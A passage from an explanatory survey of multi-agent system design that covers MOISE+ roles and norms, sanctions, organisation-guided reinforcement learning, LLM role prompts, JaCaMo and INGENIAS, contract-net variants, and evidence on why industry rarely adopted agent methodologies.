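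An agent may combine two roles only if the specification declares them compatible. A conference could use this rule to stop authors from reviewing their own papers. If each paper has its own group, the designer declares the author and reviewer roles compatible across groups but not within a group. A researcher can then write one paper and review another.

The functional specification contains goal trees, which split a large goal into smaller ones. Agents achieve the smaller goals in sequence, in parallel or by choosing one of them. A mission is a set of goals that an agent commits to as a whole, and each mission has a minimum and maximum number of agents. The designer can also give a plan a success rate, which the system updates from experience.

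The normative specification, which the 2002 paper calls "deontic", connects roles to missions. A permission allows an agent playing the role to commit to the mission, and an obligation requires it to. Either can be limited to certain times, such as Sunday afternoons.

### A team that misses a deadline

The *Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) has a team small enough to follow through all three. Three agents, named Jaime, Jomi and Olivier after the authors, want to write a paper. The structure is one group with an editor, Jaime, and two writers. The goal tree begins with a draft that contains the title, the abstract and the section names. Then come the sections, and after them the conclusion and the references, which the agents can do side by side. Three missions cover the work:

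| Mission | Agents needed | Who | Rule | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage the paper | Exactly 1 | Editor | May | None |
| Write sections | 1 to 5 | Writer | Must | 1 day |
| Compile references | Exactly 1 | Writer | Must | 1 day |

Suppose that both writers like writing and neither likes references.

| Time | Event | State of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Jaime starts the paper and commits to managing it | No goal is open, because two missions have no agent |
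| Monday, 11:00 | Jomi and Olivier commit to writing sections | Still no goal is open |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The day runs out | Nobody has taken the references |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Olivier takes the references | Jaime can begin the draft |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | Jaime finishes the draft | Jomi and Olivier can begin the sections |
| Friday, 17:00 | Jomi reports its sections finished, Olivier does not | The conclusion and the references remain closed |

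The missed deadline on Tuesday holds up everybody, including Jaime, whose work has nothing to do with references, because the tutorial's procedure doesn't open any goal until every mission has the agents it needs. This strict rule lets the team discover the gap on the second day instead of after finishing the paper without references.

It is harder to say who is at fault, because the obligation applies to all writers but the mission has room for only one. On a literal reading, both Jomi and Olivier have broken it. Yet if Olivier had taken the references on Monday, Jomi could not have complied. The program should drop the obligation for everyone else once a mission is full. In a larger team, the designer might do better to create a separate role for the references, so that one agent has the duty.

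Olivier's slow writing caused Friday's delay, but it breaks no rule in the table. An obligation in MOISE+ requires an agent to commit to a mission, and Olivier has done so. The paper still cannot move on, because by default a goal counts as achieved only when every agent committed to it reports success. The designer could require only one agent to report success, or give the sections their own deadline. The system also relies on Jomi's own report that its sections are finished. In the warehouse, a scanner at the dock confirmed that box 7 had arrived, but few teams have a similar way to check that a paragraph is good.

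### Preventing and punishing

The specification shows that somebody missed a deadline, but Hübner and colleagues (2002) leave open how agents come to follow or break the rules. *S-Moise+* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2005) fills part of this gap with a software layer that makes agents respect an organisation's constraints. *Organisational Programming* (Hübner, 2009) names two ways such software can constrain agents, regimentation and enforcement.

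Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible. In the tutorial's football simulator, a back who tries to become goalkeeper as well gets an error message and stays a back. Under enforcement, the action remains possible, but the system detects it and responds, usually with a sanction such as a fine or the loss of a role. *Multi-Agent Organizational Model for eContracting*, by Gâteau, Khadraoui and colleagues, extends MOISE+ for electronic contracts and adds sanctions, which suit business partners who run their own software.

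Prevention has two limits. A system can block a forbidden act, but it can't block an omission. No software layer could have stopped Olivier from writing slowly. Prevention also blocks an action when it would be the right one. A job terminal that rejects every robot with less than a fifth of its charge will also reject the one that stands 5 metres from an urgent box of medicines. If the rule were enforced with a fine instead, that robot could break it and pay the fine.

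For a fine to deter an agent that only counts its own gains, it has to satisfy a simple condition:

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a contractor's robot earns an extra 4 euros by jumping the queue at the charger, and the supervisor notices one case in five. To deter this, the fine has to be more than 20 euros. If a sensor at the charger catches every case, a fine above 4 euros is enough, so better monitoring allows lower fines.

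A barrier works on any agent, including a script that follows a fixed path, but a fine influences only an agent that can foresee it and change its plans, or one whose owner will reprogram it after being billed. An organisation that assumes nothing about how its members think can therefore rely on barriers but not on fines.

Electronic institutions enforce their rules strictly, because members can act only by sending messages that the rules permit at that point. Researchers in Barcelona developed them from a model of a Spanish fish auction. In the Fishmarket system, as Zambonelli and colleagues describe it, each agent in the auction interacts only through its own controller agent. The controller can hold back a bid that a buyer sends after the auctioneer has sold the fish. Kiko's adapters also check messages against a protocol, but a dishonest trader could remove an adapter because it is part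 of the trader's own software, whereas the controller belongs to the auction house.

This gives strangers good reason to trust the procedure, but a controller can check only the form and timing of a message, not whether the catch is fresh. The auction also blocks every legitimate move that its designers failed to foresee. That is probably acceptable in an auction, where the moves are few and traditional, but much less so in a warehouse, where accidents such as falling cartons can require actions that nobody planned for.

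### Roles for agents that learn

In all these systems, a programmer writes the agents' behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. When several agents learn together, they may divide the work in ways that their designers can neither explain nor control. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) uses MOISE+ roles and missions to guide the learning.

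A role becomes a rule that lists the permitted actions for each situation, given what the agent has seen and done so far. The designer sets the rule's hardness between 0 and 1. At 1, which is full regimentation, the agent can choose only permitted actions. At 0, which is pure sanction, it can choose any action but receives a penalty for those outside its role. At 0.8, it must stay within its role in 80 per cent of its choices on average, and a fifth of the penalty applies.

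A mission becomes a bonus, which the agent receives when its history contains the steps that mark a goal. The size of the bonus depends on whether the role must pursue the mission or only may:

weight of the bonus = 1 / (1 − p + ε)

Here p is 1 for an obligation and 0 for a permission, and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1, an obligation multiplies the bonus by 10, while a permission multiplies it by about 0.9. A learner has no concept of duty, but the larger bonus gives it a much stronger incentive to fulfil an obligation.

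Soulé and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings. Predators hunted prey, cooks shared a kitchen in the game Overcooked, robots moved goods through a warehouse, and defenders protected a computer network. The researchers first trained agents without an organisation, then trained new ones with hardness set to 1. In three settings they also tried a version modelled on AGR, with roles but no explicit goals. The table gives total rewards, and the last column shows how often agents broke the rules when nothing held them to their roles.

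| Setting | No organisation | Roles only | Roles and missions | Rule-breaking without organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 | 12.3% |
| Kitchen | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 | 7.1% |
| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 | 7.8% |
| Network defence | 162.4 | not tested | 188.9 | 12.2% |

With roles and missions, rewards rose by 12 to 23 per cent and varied less between runs. Rule-breaking necessarily fell to zero, because agents at hardness 1 have no forbidden actions to choose from. The higher rewards are more interesting, because restrictions could easily have lowered them. The agents also reached stable performance sooner, and the researchers think this is because roles and missions left them fewer possibilities to search.

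The middle column suggests that the missions produced most of the gain. In the kitchen, roles alone added less than one point out of 43, and even in the warehouse they accounted for less than half of the gain. Bonuses for intermediate steps are a well-known way to speed up learning, with or without an organisation. Testing the same bonuses without roles would show how much the roles contribute.

Soulé and colleagues also tested whether the trained agents behave like an organisation. They grouped similar sequences of actions, treated each cluster as an implicit role and measured how closely the agents kept to these roles. The scores rose from 0.43–0.50 to 0.83–0.91. However, the clustering needs manual tuning, and agents restricted to certain actions will naturally look more regular. The researchers also note a possible bias in their tests, because they wrote rules to cover every observation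 the agents could make. Outside such tests, agents could encounter situations the rules don't cover, such as a warehouse robot finding a leaking carton for the first time.

### Roles as prompts

Developers of early LLM systems could assign a role much more easily, by describing it in the prompt. In 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev imitated a software company. MetaGPT had a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, and each agent's prompt gave it a job title, a goal and some constraints. The agents passed on documents in a set order, from requirements to design to code. ChatDev used titles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer, and had the agents talk in pairs, one stage at a time.

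Both systems mixed the two kinds of control, though their developers did not describe it in these terms. Ordinary code fixed the order of the stages, so the engineer could not start before the architect had delivered a design. Only the prompts specified how agents should behave within a stage. The same model could play every part, so the prompt was almost all that distinguished a reviewer from a programmer. A reviewer instructed to comment on the code without changing it can still overwrite the programmer's work if it has a tool for saving files.

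## Joining the four viewpoints in one design

A reviewer agent can overwrite a programmer's code if nothing connects its role, which the organisation defines, to its file tool, which the environment provides. Even if the designer has described both correctly, someone still has to link them, for example by offering the save operation only to agents in the programmer role.

Perception and action connect an agent to its environment, and a role connects it to an organisation. A norm connects the organisation to action, because it requires whoever plays a role to achieve some goal, and the agent then has to act. A single delivery in the warehouse uses all of these links:

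1. Robot 3 takes the role of picker in the dispatch group.
2. A norm obliges the picker to achieve the goal `box_at_dock`.
3. Robot 3 decides to comply, adopts the goal and looks for a plan.
4. The last step of the plan operates the dock terminal, which records the box.
5. The supervisor, which observes the terminal, now believes that the box has arrived.
6. Robot 3 reports the goal as achieved, and the organisation opens the next goal, loading the lorry.

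Suppose the norm uses the name `box_at_dock`, but robot 3's plan is for a goal called `deliver_box`. The robot can carry the box and the norm is sensible, yet the delivery stops at step 3. Neither a test of the robot alone nor a review of the norms would reveal the fault.

### Ready-made components: Volcano and MASK

Volcano and MASK follow Vowels most closely. The designer chooses a model for each letter, and the platform helps assemble them into a system. According to Boissier and colleagues, an agent can range from a simple automaton to a complex knowledge-based program, and an organisation from a hierarchy to a market.

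Designers use MASK after the analysis, when they know what the agents have to do. According to *MASK*, they can take existing models and software components from each of its four toolboxes or build new ones. A team that has modelled a warehouse floor as a grid could therefore reuse the grid in its next project and replace only the agents.

In Volcano, a component can be split into parts. For example, a bidding protocol could have one part in every robot and another in the dispatcher. Between development and deployment, the designer describes the main parts of the system in a special language, Madel.

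Ricordel and Demazeau credit the approach with more flexibility, better reuse and lower development costs. These benefits depend on the parts fitting together. If each of the four toolboxes contains three models, a designer can combine them in 81 ways, and 54 pairs of models from different toolboxes might have to work together. Some pairs will not work together; for example, an organisation model that issues obligations is of little use to automata that only react to their immediate surroundings.

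### Linked metamodels: INGENIAS

INGENIAS, a methodology and set of tools from Madrid, connects the viewpoints in the specification and then generates code from it. Bernon, Cossentino and Pavón (2005) list its five viewpoints in *Agent-oriented software engineering*, a comparison of metamodels. Pavón is one of the developers of INGENIAS.

| Viewpoint | What the designer describes |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Groups, workflows, shared goals, and which members are subordinate to which |
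| Agent | Each agent's roles, goals, tasks and initial mental state |
| Interaction | Who takes part, what goal the exchange serves and which protocol it follows |
| Tasks and goals | How goals and tasks relate, what each task needs and produces, and what it changes |
| Environment | What agents can perceive, which resources exist and who manages them |

Vowels has no letter for tasks or goals. In INGENIAS, an agent, an organisation or an interaction can pursue a goal, so goals would not fit neatly under any one of the other viewpoints. A task may also change either the environment or an agent's mental state. A separate diagram for tasks and goals lets a designer trace the goal of delivering box 7 from the organisation down to the tasks that achieve it.

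The drawback is that the same element can appear in several diagrams, so if a designer renames the picker's task in one, the others have to change as well. The tools help by keeping a dictionary of all elements, where the designer can search for an element, reuse it across diagrams or remove it from all of them at once.

The connections are lines between elements. Gascueña, Navarro and colleagues show this in *IDK and ICARO* with a project on smart homes. They represent a resource in the environment as an "application". One kind of line means that an agent can use the application's services, and another means that the agent perceives events from it. If a warehouse robot has only the first kind of line to the dock terminal, it can record a box but will not notice when another robot records one. A message is a separate element with lines to its sender and receivers.

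A tool can check a design for missing pieces before anyone writes code. In the process described in *INGENIAS Development Kit* (Gomez-Sanz, Fuentes and colleagues, 2008), the developer draws the specification and starts the generator, which lists missing elements and incorrect combinations. Once the developer has fixed these, the generator produces Java code for the agent platform JADE. The program runs, but the developer still has to write the code that turns each task's inputs into outputs. Another tool copies this code back into the specification so that the next round of generation doesn't erase it.

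The generator's main advantage is that the same kind of specification can serve more than one platform. Gascueña and colleagues wrote a generator for a different framework, ICARO, without starting from scratch. But they also found limits in the notation. The editor could not draw a transition from a state back to itself, so they drew a copy of the state and connected the two. They also had no direct way to specify how many copies of a resource should run, so they put the number in a comment. Fragments of one code template cannot be reused in another, so developers copy and paste them, which makes the generator harder to maintain.

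The generated program can still lose part of the design because, as Boissier and colleagues point out, JADE has almost no concepts for organisations and environments. A running agent can look up its duties only if the generator has added code for this.

### One set of concepts: JaCaMo

In *Multi-agent Oriented Programming with JaCaMo*, Boissier, Bordini and colleagues (2013) combined three existing platforms: Jason for agents, CArtAgO for environments and Moise for organisations. The programmer and the running agents can still use the designer's concepts. Agents perceive and operate artefacts, as robot 1 did with the stock list, and can adopt goals that the organisation assigns as their own.

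The organisation also runs as a set of artefacts. Robot 3 can take a role by calling an operation, and it perceives a new obligation the same way it perceives a change in the stock list. Agents can also see the organisation's specification, so an agent that understands the format can reason about the rules and even change them while the system runs.

JaCaMo includes a library of plans that turn every obligation into a goal, but a programmer can leave it out and write an agent that weighs each obligation against its own interests.

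Most of the links depend on matching names, which keeps programs short but causes faults like the one with `deliver_box`. Boissier and colleagues mention that a shared vocabulary could translate between names, but do not use one in their examples. If an agent calls an operation that several artefacts offer and does not specify which artefact, the platform picks one and reports no error. In a warehouse with two docks, a robot that calls `unload` could therefore record its box at the wrong dock.

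The close integration also makes it harder to bring in other technology. Gascueña and colleagues, who were promoting a rival framework, complain that the BDI language makes JaCaMo less reusable across applications. Boissier and colleagues partly agree, accepting that building on three specific platforms limits how openly JaCaMo can work with others. Agents written in other languages could in principle join through shared artefacts or FIPA messages. A designer who dislikes the BDI model can choose a different one in Volcano, but dropping it from JaCaMo would mean losing many of the links as well.

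The basic platform has no separate component for interaction, so a programmer who wants to understand or change a protocol may have to look in the agents' plans, the artefacts and the organisation. Zatelli, Ricci and Hübner (2016), in *Integrating interaction with agents, environment, and organisation in JaCaMo*, give interaction its own component and language. Because the protocol is then outside the agents, developers can change it without changing the agents' code, and the system can use it to regulate agents written by unknown programmers. In 2019, Boissier and colleagues still described this feature as under development.

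### Two axes instead of four viewpoints: MASQ

Tiberiu Stratulat, Jacques Ferber and John Tranier proposed MASQ in 2009. It replaces the four viewpoints with two questions: whether something is internal or external, and whether it is individual or collective. The answers give four quadrants:

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | An agent's beliefs and goals | Its body and behaviour, and the objects around it |
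| Collective | Shared norms and meanings | The spaces and structures that agents share |

Suppose somebody stretches red tape across aisle 1. The tape is an external object. Robot 3's belief that the tape is there is internal and individual, while the convention that red tape means "no entry" is internal and collective. If the contractor's robot sees the tape but does not know the convention, it will drive through. A designer who uses the four viewpoints might list the tape under the environment and the ban under the organisation, but forget to record the convention that connects them.

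MASQ makes such gaps easier to find. Ferber's earlier model, AGR, excluded mental states from the description of an organisation, but MASQ includes an internal side for the group as well as for the agent.

The quadrants are less helpful for dividing up programming work. An organisation's structure falls in the collective external quadrant and its norms in the collective internal one. Interaction has no quadrant of its own because it runs between them. Nobody can inspect a shared meaning directly, so the programmer has to store the convention about red tape either in every robot, where the copies may diverge, or in a rulebook that all the robots must consult.

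### One task, built three ways

In their 2019 paper, Boissier and colleagues show how much depends on where a designer places a function. They program a simple contract net in JaCaMo with one initiator, agent 1, which seeks another agent to carry out task t1. Agent 2 always charges 300. Agent 3 sets its price at random, at 533 in the run they describe. Agent 4 has a plan only for a different task and does not reply.

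| | Messages | Shared artefact | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns what | Only agent 1 sees the bids; everyone hears who won | Every observer sees the best bid so far and the winner | Members see the roles, duties and open goals; the bids need a separate channel |
| An agent that arrives after the call | Misses the auction | Can find the artefact and bid before the deadline | Can find out how to take part, if it joins the organisation in time |
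| Where the decision is made | In agent 1's plan | The artefact ranks the bids, and agent 1 names the winner | In agent 1's plan for announcing the winner |
| What must change to rank bids differently | Agent 1's plan | The artefact's code | Agent 1's plan |
| What must change to alter the procedure | The plans of the agents involved | The artefact and often the bidders' plans | The specification, plus a plan for any new goal |

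**With messages**, agent 1 asks all the other agents for their prices and waits two seconds. The replies become its beliefs that agent 2 charges 300 and agent 3 charges 533. It picks the lower price and tells everyone that agent 2 has won. Agent 2 then starts work.

Agent 4 would answer only if the question came from a friend and agent 4 had a plan for the task. Agent 1 cannot see these conditions, and it cannot rule out that agent 4 crashed or took three seconds to reply.

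The two broadcasts reach every agent in the system, including those with no interest in the task. With *n* other agents and *b* bids, the number of messages is:

question + bids + result = n + b + n

This takes eight messages with the three other agents in the example, but would take 202 with a hundred. If the bidders are to see each other's offers, they have to broadcast those too, so two bids among a hundred agents take 200 messages instead of two.

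This version does make it easy to change how agent 1 chooses. To make agent 1 prefer reliable agents to cheap ones, a programmer can edit its plan without changing the bidders. A new procedure, such as a second round of bidding, would require changes to the bidders' plans as well.

**With an artefact**, agent 1 creates a kind of noticeboard for t1. The noticeboard shows the task, the best proposal so far and, at the end, the winner. Agent 1 announces it with a broadcast, and interested agents focus on it. Agent 4 does not, so it receives no further updates on the auction. Agent 3 bids first, and agent 2 then places a better bid.

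The paper then names agent 3 as the winner, but this is probably a slip. Agent 2 made the better bid, 300 against agent 3's 533, and Boissier and colleagues state that the output is the same as in the message version, where agent 2 won. Agent 3 draws its prices at random, so it could have made another offer below 300, but the paper lists no such bid.

The noticeboard lets agents respond to each other. Boissier and colleagues include a bidding plan in which an agent always undercuts the current best offer, so it wins unless the deadline arrives just before its last bid. If two agents used this plan, they would keep undercutting each other until time ran out, and the one with the faster connection might win. The plan should therefore include a minimum price.

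Open bidding can also cost agent 1 money. Agent 2 charges a fixed 300 in the example, but a shrewder agent with the same costs would see the offer of 533 and bid 532. In the original contract net the bids are sealed, so agent 2 would have to guess how low to bid.

**With an organisation**, the procedure becomes a sequence of three goals: call for proposals, bid and announce the winner. There is exactly one initiator and at least one participant. Norms oblige the initiator to make the call and the announcement, and participants to bid. Boissier and colleagues use this specification to recruit agents for two other tasks. The goal of making a call takes the task as a parameter, so the same specification also works for t1. The specification does not determine how a bid reaches agent 1, so the agents' plans still have to use messages or an artefact.

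Agent 4's silence is now a violation if it has taken the role of participant, because that role obliges it to bid. Its silence could also delay the announcement, just as Olivier's unfinished sections held up the conclusion of the team's paper. An agent with no plan for t1 should therefore not take the role. If the designer wants bidding to be voluntary, a permission would be better than an obligation.

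After the announcement, agent 1 sets up a second group, takes the role of hirer and asks the winner to become a contractor. The contractor then has an explicit duty to do the work. In the message version, agent 2 did the task only because its programmer had given it a plan for what to do after winning.

If the contractor misses its deadline, the platform informs the agents working on the same set of goals. Any of them can respond, for example by adding the contractor's name to a blacklist, which is another artefact. In the paper's example, the agent that responds also marks the unfinished goal as achieved so the others can continue. This would be risky in a warehouse, because the records would show box 7 at the dock while it was still on the shelf. A separate status for abandoned goals would be safer.

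Designers can change the order of goals or the number of agents in a role by editing the specification, without changing the agents' code or stopping the system. But if a designer adds a goal called `check_insurance`, at least one agent must have a plan for it under that name, or the auction will stop at that goal.

### What the artefact takes from the agent

Moving a decision out of an agent reduces what the agent can decide. Boissier and colleagues give this warning about the noticeboard, which finds the best proposal for the agent. Suppose agent 2 has failed to finish its last three jobs, and agent 1 would rather pay agent 3 the full 533. Agent 1 can make that choice in the message version because it knows both bids. In the artefact version, it sees only agent 2's offer of 300. It could still name another winner, but it would have to do so without seeing agent 3's offer.

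The bidders lose some freedom too. If the artefact compares only prices, an agent that asks for 320 but can start immediately cannot present that advantage. A programmer could add the starting time to the bids, but would then have to decide how many minutes are worth one unit of money. In the message version, agent 1 could make that judgement itself.

These restrictions can be useful when the agents come from unknown programmers. In the message version, agent 1 could give the job to a partner at 533 and tell everyone that this was the lowest bid. With the noticeboard, agent 1 could still name the partner as winner, but the other agents would have seen the offer of 300. The artefact also has to check who is calling its operations, because otherwise a bidder could declare itself the winner.

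An organisation in JaCaMo leaves more of the decision to the agents than an artefact does, because its norms oblige agents to act without forcing them. Agent 1 can neglect its duty to announce a winner and accept a sanction, but it cannot make the artefact rank a bid of 533 above one of 300. A designer who is unsure whether the cheapest bid is always the best could have the artefact keep a public list of all the bids and leave the ranking to agent 1. Latecomers could still take part and cheating would still be visible, but agent 1 would again have to store and compare every bid.

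## What comparisons and experiments show about the methodologies

The three versions of the auction show that programmers can build the same system in several ways, but not whether a methodology would help a team choose well among them. Testing that requires comparing people who use one methodology with people who use another, or none. Researchers have seldom done this and have mostly scored methodologies against checklists instead.

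### Scores on a checklist

*A framework for evaluating agent-oriented methodologies* (Sturm and Shehory, 2004) proposes a checklist with four headings: concepts and properties, notation and modelling techniques, process, and pragmatics (practical matters such as tools). These headings are unrelated to the four viewpoints, since they describe a methodology rather than a system. In the warehouse example, a rater might ask under "concepts" whether a method can express that a robot may refuse a job, and under "process" whether it explains how to derive a list of agents from a list of goals.

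Dam and Winikoff (2004), in *Comparing Agent-Oriented Methodologies*, used almost the same headings for MaSE, Prometheus and Tropos. To make the comparison more objective, they sent a questionnaire to the methods' creators and added an experimental evaluation. Seeking outside opinions was sensible because Winikoff is one of the two developers of Prometheus. But the questionnaire probably made the ratings better informed rather than more neutral, because a method's creators know it best and also have the strongest reason to rate it favourably.

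The developers of PosoMAS, a process for building open, self-organising agent systems, consider Tran and Low's 2005 comparison, which merges criteria from earlier checklists, the most complete. They applied related criteria to PosoMAS, Prometheus, ASPECS and O-MaSE, the successor to MaSE. According to their *Qualitative Comparison of Agent-oriented Software Engineering Processes*, the data on Prometheus come partly from a text by its developers, and the ratings of O-MaSE rest mainly on a paper co-written by DeLoach, who helped create MaSE. A thoroughly documented method could therefore score higher than one that works better.

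Checklists also give little information about how much effort a method takes. A method gets a tick for "supports protocols" whether a designer needs an hour or a week to specify one.

### Which viewpoints each method covers

Checklists are more reliable on plain facts, such as which models a method contains. *Understanding Agent-Oriented Software Engineering methodologies* (Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández, 2015) lists the tasks, tools and notations of thirteen methods. The table below sorts the models and design tasks of six of them by viewpoint and adds INGENIAS, whose own viewpoints include all four. A dash means the list has no separate item for that viewpoint.

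| Method | Agent | Interaction | Environment | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia (extended) | Agent and services models | Interaction model | Environmental model | Roles, rules and structure |
| PASSI | Agent structure and behaviour | Protocol description | – | Role description |
| Tropos | Rationale diagram, state charts | Sequence diagrams | – | Actor diagram |
| Prometheus | Agent overview | Protocol and acquaintance diagrams | – | – |
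| MaSE | Agent architecture, concurrent tasks | Conversation diagrams | – | Role model |
| ADELFE | Agent design | Interaction languages, protocol simulation | Description of the environment | – |
| INGENIAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every method in the table covers agents and interaction, but four of the seven have no separate model of the environment. Of the five newer methods that Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández examined, only DSML4MAS lists an environment model.

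Some of the entries are debatable. Tropos gets credit for organisation because its actor diagram shows who depends on whom, but the diagram contains no groups or norms. Prometheus has a dash for the environment, although Molesini and colleagues credited it with weak support. A dash can also mark a deliberate omission, as in ADELFE, which is meant for systems whose organisation emerges while they run, so a designer would not draw it in advance.

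The table can help a team choose a method for a particular problem. If the warehouse's main difficulty is ten robots sharing a floor and a stock list, a team that chooses MaSE will have to add its own way of describing both. But a method with full coverage isn't necessarily better. A team using INGENIAS has more diagrams to keep consistent, and a small system may not justify the extra work.

### Experiments with people

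The best experimental evidence is about an early step, reading a requirements model. *Comparing the comprehensibility of requirements models expressed in Use Case and Tropos* (Hadar, Reinhartz-Berger and colleagues, 2013) reports one experiment and two replications with a total of 79 information systems students. A use case describes step by step how somebody uses a system. In the warehouse, it would start with the pharmacy placing an order and the system confirming it, whereas a Tropos model would start with the pharmacy's goal of getting its medicines today.

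The researchers set three tasks that analysts do in practice: matching a written description to the parts of a model, understanding the model without the description, and changing the model. They analysed each experiment separately and then combined the results. The students appeared to understand the Tropos models better on all three tasks but took longer, so their productivity was similar with both kinds of model.

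As an invented example, one student might get 18 answers right in 45 minutes with Tropos, while another gets 16 right in 40 minutes with use cases. Both average 0.4 correct answers per minute. A manager might still prefer Tropos, because a misunderstood requirement can take far more than five minutes to correct later. For a simple system, where hardly anyone would misread either model, the faster notation would be the better choice.

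*An empirical study of requirements model understanding* had earlier reported preliminary results in the same direction, but it belongs to the same line of research and so adds little independent support. Two of the six researchers behind the 2013 paper, Anna Perini and Angelo Susi, had also worked on a development tool for Tropos. The replications somewhat reduce the risk of a chance result, but not the risk of bias in the choice of tasks or example systems. All the participants were students, and analysts with years of practice in use cases might do better with the notation they know.

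The experiments also compare goals with scenarios rather than agents with objects. Prometheus, MaSE and ADELFE all include use cases or similar scenarios, so the results are evidence against part of their approach as much as against conventional methods. The students' tasks ended with the model, so the experiments don't show whether a team that understands its requirements will go on to design a good system.

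A stronger test would have several teams build the same system with different methods. The developers of PosoMAS consider a truly fair trial impossible, because nobody can put together teams with the same knowledge, dedication and leadership. They describe two compromises that researchers have tried. In one, a single team builds the system several times, but it learns from each attempt, so the last method has an advantage. In the other, each team uses the method it already knows well, so the results reflect the team's skill as well as the method's quality.

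Researchers can compare methodologies without identical teams if they use enough teams and assign the methods at random, because differences in skill then tend to even out. The main obstacle is the amount of work. Thirty teams of four people working for a month would take ten person-years, and the result would apply only to small systems.

### Evidence from companies

Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández mention one attempt to compare the costs of agent-oriented and object-oriented development. In a 2005 paper, Gómez-Sanz and others estimated both costs using data from real work for Telefónica I+D, the research arm of the Spanish telephone company. The estimate favoured agent-oriented development, but they wanted more data and larger projects before treating this as confirmed.

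Their caution is justified, because an estimate based on work for one company can't separate the effect of a method from the effects of the people who used it or the kind of software they were building. Gómez-Sanz is also one of the developers of INGENIAS, so people with no stake in agent methods need to confirm the result.

According to Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández, most case studies of agent methods involve a few people for some months, while industrial software projects often employ tens to hundreds of people full time. A hundred people working for two years do 80 times as many person-years of work as five people working for six months. A method that helps five people who share an office might do little for a hundred who rarely meet, although the larger team could also benefit most from explicit roles and protocols.

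They regard the transport system that Weyns and Egemin developed between 2004 and 2007 as real validation. Weyns concluded from it that a team should put effort into the system's architecture, document it well and integrate agent methods with mainstream software engineering. Only the last lesson is specific to agents. The project also adapted its method from general ones from the US Software Engineering Institute, so it is better evidence for agents as a design idea than for any methodology in the table.

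Pechoucek and Thompson (2006), in *Agents in Industry*, also found some successful industrial cases but judged that agent technology had suffered from hype and lost momentum.

### Why few companies adopted the methods

One explanation is that there were too many methods. Arazy and Woo (2002), in *Analysis and design of agent-oriented information systems*, counted nineteen, most of them from universities. None was a standard or the best overall. Many did not make clear whether they were for analysing a business or designing its software, so teams had trouble telling which one they needed.

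Arazy and Woo found that each method concentrated on a different aspect of a system, so teams could in principle combine the best parts of several. A FIPA working group has published descriptions of several methods' processes to make this easier. However, the parts have to fit together, and choosing among the parts of nineteen methods requires more expertise than choosing one method.

*Increasing Accessibility in Agent-Oriented Methodologies (2006)*, a doctoral thesis from Southampton, attributes the limited use of agent methods to a lack of tools, incomplete coverage of the development cycle and dependence on particular platforms. By 2015 the complaint about tools was much weaker, because Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández could list at least one tool for every phase that PASSI, Tropos and Prometheus covered. Industry still had not adopted the methods, so a lack of tools cannot have been the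 only obstacle.

A design can also lose its connection to the code. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández report that developers had to turn a Tropos specification into code entirely by hand. The Prometheus tool could export a design to the agent platform JACK but could not import changes made there. If a programmer fixed the endless loop in plan P4 directly in the code, the design would still contain the loop, and a later export could put it back. Supporters of INGENIAS can reply that its tools copy changes in both directions, and supporters of JaCaMo can reply that agents, artefacts and roles still exist in the running program. Both solutions require the team to accept particular tools or platforms, which was one of the thesis's complaints.

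Maintenance probably matters more than any of these. The thirteen methods that Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández examined include the following numbers with some support for each phase:

| Phase | Methods with some support |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 12 |
| Design | 12 |
| Implementation | 10 |
| Testing | 4 |
| Installation | 2 |
| Maintenance | 1 |

INGENIAS is the only method that supports maintenance. Even these figures overstate the methods' support, because some entries are only a notation or an automatic transformation with no guidance on how to use it.

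Cernuzzi and Zambonelli (2011), in *Adaptive organizational changes in agent-oriented methodologies*, cite older research on information systems that put maintenance at almost 60 per cent of a system's total cost. They know of no such studies for multi-agent systems but expect a similar or higher share. At 60 per cent, a method that halved all other costs would save 20 per cent of the total, but it would lose that saving if it also made maintenance a third more expensive.

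Researchers have found that methodologies typically assume an organisation that stays the same after delivery. Their example is a conference that needs a different structure when it receives more papers. The organisers learn how many papers there are only a few days before reviewing starts, so a development team that has to go back to its role diagrams and regenerate the code may not finish in time.

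Cernuzzi and Zambonelli consider a catalogue of ready-made organisations but doubt that anyone can foresee every case. They also think that systems that reorganise themselves are not yet reliable enough. As a compromise, they propose a methodology that lets a designer easily replace one structure with another. This seems reasonable for the conference, where the rules, such as the number of reviews per paper, usually stay the same while the structure changes.

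Clients may have had no reason to care about the methodologies, because they buy a system if its quality is acceptable for the price, whatever method produced it. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández report this as a lesson from a 2012 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre, where researchers met people from industry. On this view, better diagrams would not have won many customers, but a convincing comparison of costs might have.

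Michael Georgeff, who helped develop one of the earliest agent methods, proposed in 2009 that researchers add agent concepts to mainstream technologies instead of trying to replace them. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández partly agree, but they point out that MAS-CommonKADS extended a successful conventional method in 1997 and industry did not adopt that either. They would start from what software engineers expect of any methodology and then fill the gaps in what agent methodologies cover, especially the work after delivery.

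This remedy assumes that companies choose methods by the standards of software engineering textbooks. The evidence is indirect. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández cite a survey from 2000 in which practitioners rated 75 topics, with software architecture among the top four. The survey helps identify what developers value, but not why they passed over agent methods. Companies have adopted LLM agents without waiting for a mature methodology, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

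### How developers engineer LLM agents in 2026

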